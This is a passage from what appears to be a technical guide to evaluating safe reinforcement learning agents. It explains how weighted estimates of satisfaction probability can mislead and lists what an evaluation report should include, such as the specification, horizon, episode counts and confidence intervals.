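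A lower bound on the satisfaction probability would catch this case. If five of the 100 trips crossed the ice safely, each would count 19 times and the others would count as 0. The estimate would be 0.95, but the t-test's lower bound would be only about 0.26.

This problem is less likely in Berducci and Grosu's own experiment, where a cart learns to balance a pole, because the starting policy is random and should fail often. Their method was slower than ordinary training at a well-chosen learning rate. At ten times that rate, the cost of their method fell steadily, while the cost of ordinary training varied wildly.

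### What to report

The output of Gros and colleagues' tool is a good starting point, because it lists the statistical method, mean, standard deviation, interval and number of episodes for every property. A report on a safe reinforcement learning agent should give at least the following, with the long route as an example:

- The specification, such as G ¬fallen, and how the evaluator detects a violation.
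- The horizon, here 20 steps, and the treatment of truncated episodes.
- The discount factor, here 0.95, and whether the return includes any penalties.
- The evaluation mode, including whether the policy was frozen, whether it sampled its actions or took the most probable ones, and whether a shield was on.
- The numbers of episodes, violations and inconclusive episodes, here 2,000, 10 and 0.
- An interval for each metric, with its method and confidence level, the plan for any repeated checks, and how the evaluator chose the checkpoint.
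- Both metrics for every seed, with the number of episodes for each.

The raw counts are especially useful because they let readers apply their own threshold. With 10 falls in 2,000 trips, the long route passes at a threshold of 0.99, but an owner who requires 0.995 would have to call it undecided.
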